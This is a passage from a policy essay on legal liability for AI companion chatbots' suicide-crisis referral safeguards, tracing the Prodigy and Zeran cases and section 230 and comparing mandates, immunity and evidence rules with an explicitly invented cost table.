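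Its competitor Prodigy wanted to be a family service. It had content guidelines, software that screened messages for offensive words, and "board leaders" who could delete posts. In 1994, an anonymous user wrote on one of its boards that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president had committed fraud. Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy. The brokerage's president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud in a separate case.

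In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that Prodigy was a publisher because it controlled what appeared on its boards and advertised that it did. A publisher can be liable for a defamatory statement as if it had written it. Prodigy's safeguards had therefore put it in a worse legal category than a competitor that checked nothing. The companion app's lawyer fears a very similar result. The judge doubted that the ruling would make services give up moderation, since customers might pay for a service that controlled its content, but Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues that if the ruling had stood, the smart legal advice would have been "don't touch anything".

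Congress passed section 230 of the Communications Decency Act less than a year later. Section 230(c)(1) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. Section 230(c)(2) protects "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material the service considers objectionable. Together they removed the penalty for moderating that the Prodigy decision had created, but they didn't require any service to moderate.

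This protection left some people harmed by others' posts unable to recover damages from the company that hosted them. In 1995, somebody posted fake advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. He received death threats and asked the company to remove the posts, but more appeared. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that section 230 barred his claim even though he had told the company about the posts. He might have won under the bookshop rule in *Cubby*.

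The precedent suggests that lawmakers can stop a safeguard from changing a company's legal category. It is less helpful as a model for chatbots, because Congress was protecting services from liability for other people's words, and a companion app writes its own replies. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* says section 230 doesn't shield generative AI, though it acknowledges that others disagree. A comparable immunity for chatbots would excuse a company for what its own product told a suicidal user, a much larger concession than Congress made to Prodigy.

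### Less liability or firmer duties

Miers and Yeh nevertheless want lawmakers to consider a shield similar to section 230. They expect companies that fear lawsuits to have their chatbots recite a helpline number and end the conversation, even though a distressed person may need to talk first. They point out that Question, Persuade, Refer, an established method of suicide prevention, builds trust before offering a referral. They also oppose applying clinical rules such as mandatory reporting to general-purpose chatbots, because fear of being reported already keeps some people from seeking help.

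Techdirt makes the same case, but it overstates California's SB 243 when it describes the law as leaving liability "waiting for any provider whose conversation is later linked to harm". A person can sue under SB 243 only for an injury that results from a violation, so a company with a compliant protocol has a good defense. The broader risk comes from ordinary negligence and product liability law, which SB 243 leaves in place and which would still apply if SB 243 were repealed.

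John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, takes the opposite view. In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*, he calls crisis detection and referral "essential safeguards" for any chatbot used for mental health support, but he wants FDA review only for those that diagnose or treat people. Under his proposal, having these safeguards would not by itself subject a chatbot to device regulation.

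Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, has doubts about some of the proposed duties and thinks existing product liability law may already cover much of the harm. It is particularly concerned about the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would require a developer whose system caused harm to prove that it had used a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. OpenAI could afford to defend such a case, but a small team that publishes an open-source model and can't control how others use it might not be able to.

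### Whether referrals help

The disagreement depends partly on what happens after a chatbot shows someone a helpline number. Miers and Yeh write that the number can cause shame or frustration, especially in people who already know about it, but their figures concern chatbots in general, not this effect.

In one study they cite, more than 1,000 Replika users answered questions about the app, and 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. That is about 3%, a striking number of people, but the answers were self-reported and don't show how those users would have fared with something else. In another survey, 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those found it helpful. Neither result shows whether a referral made anyone more or less likely to call, so they can't settle whether the mandates are wise.

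The case for referrals is no better supported in this debate. Whyte cites no trial of them. AB 1988's drafters cite crisis counselling research in support of pauses, but research on human counsellors may not apply to software that stops replying. The reports that California will collect won't show whether referrals work either, because companies only have to count the referrals they issue, not the users who called.

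A randomised trial could compare an immediate helpline message with one that first acknowledges what the user wrote. If 5% of users tapped the link in the first version and 6% in the second, researchers would need roughly 8,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. OpenAI could reach that number quickly, but a small companion app might never reach it. Tapping a link also isn't the same as getting help, so researchers would have to ask users later what they did, and a company worried about lawsuits has an obvious reason not to collect those answers.

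### Three remedies and the maker's incentive

Lawmakers could require the safeguard, stop opponents from using it to prove what the product is, or give its maker immunity. The small app's invented figures let readers compare the financial incentives. As before, the protocol halves the $100,000 a year the app expects to lose in claims, but costs $30,000 to run and adds $40,000 in regulatory risk.

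| Rule | Annual cost without a protocol | Annual cost with a protocol |
|---|---|---|
| No change in the law | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Mandate, with New York's maximum penalty all year | $5,575,000 | $80,000 to $120,000 |
| Bar on using the protocol to prove what the product is | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Immunity from claims for every chatbot maker | $0 | $70,000 |
| Immunity from claims only for makers with a protocol | $100,000 | $70,000 |

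The mandate has by far the strongest effect and may also reduce the risk of reclassification by making the protocol ordinary. But it rewards a company for having a protocol, whether or not the protocol is good. A company could technically comply with most of these laws by using a crude detector and a cold message, and Miers and Yeh expect companies to do so.

Immunity for everyone makes the protocol a worse investment than it is now, because the company would still pay for it but would no longer save money by preventing claims. Bereaved families would bear the losses that the company no longer does. Supporters could reply that these figures ignore the protocol's quality, which might improve if companies didn't fear lawsuits. Some companies would build a better protocol because they care about their users or their reputation, but the immunity itself gives them no financial reason to.

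Conditional immunity avoids much of that problem. Utah's defence is a limited version, and Kaveladze and colleagues' proposed shield for developers who follow agreed guidelines is broader. The value of either depends on its conditions. If a company can qualify by filing a document, the families of users whom a carelessly built detector missed lose their claims and get little in return.

A bar on evidence would address the admission argument most directly. Rule 407 already keeps evidence of some safety changes from juries, but only changes made after an injury. Lawmakers could extend the idea with a clause such as: "A crisis protocol, referral or disclaimer is not evidence that a product is a medical device or that its maker provides health care. This section does not exclude evidence that the maker designed or operated a safeguard carelessly." With the invented figures, this clause would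 remove the $40,000 regulatory risk and make the protocol worth adding, without affecting families' negligence and design claims.

A state could use the clause to bind its own courts and licensing boards, but only Congress could require the FDA to ignore a design feature. The clause would also have to apply equally to companies and the people suing them. If OpenAI may tell a jury that ChatGPT recommended help more than 100 times, the family should be able to respond with everything else those referrals show about how people used it.
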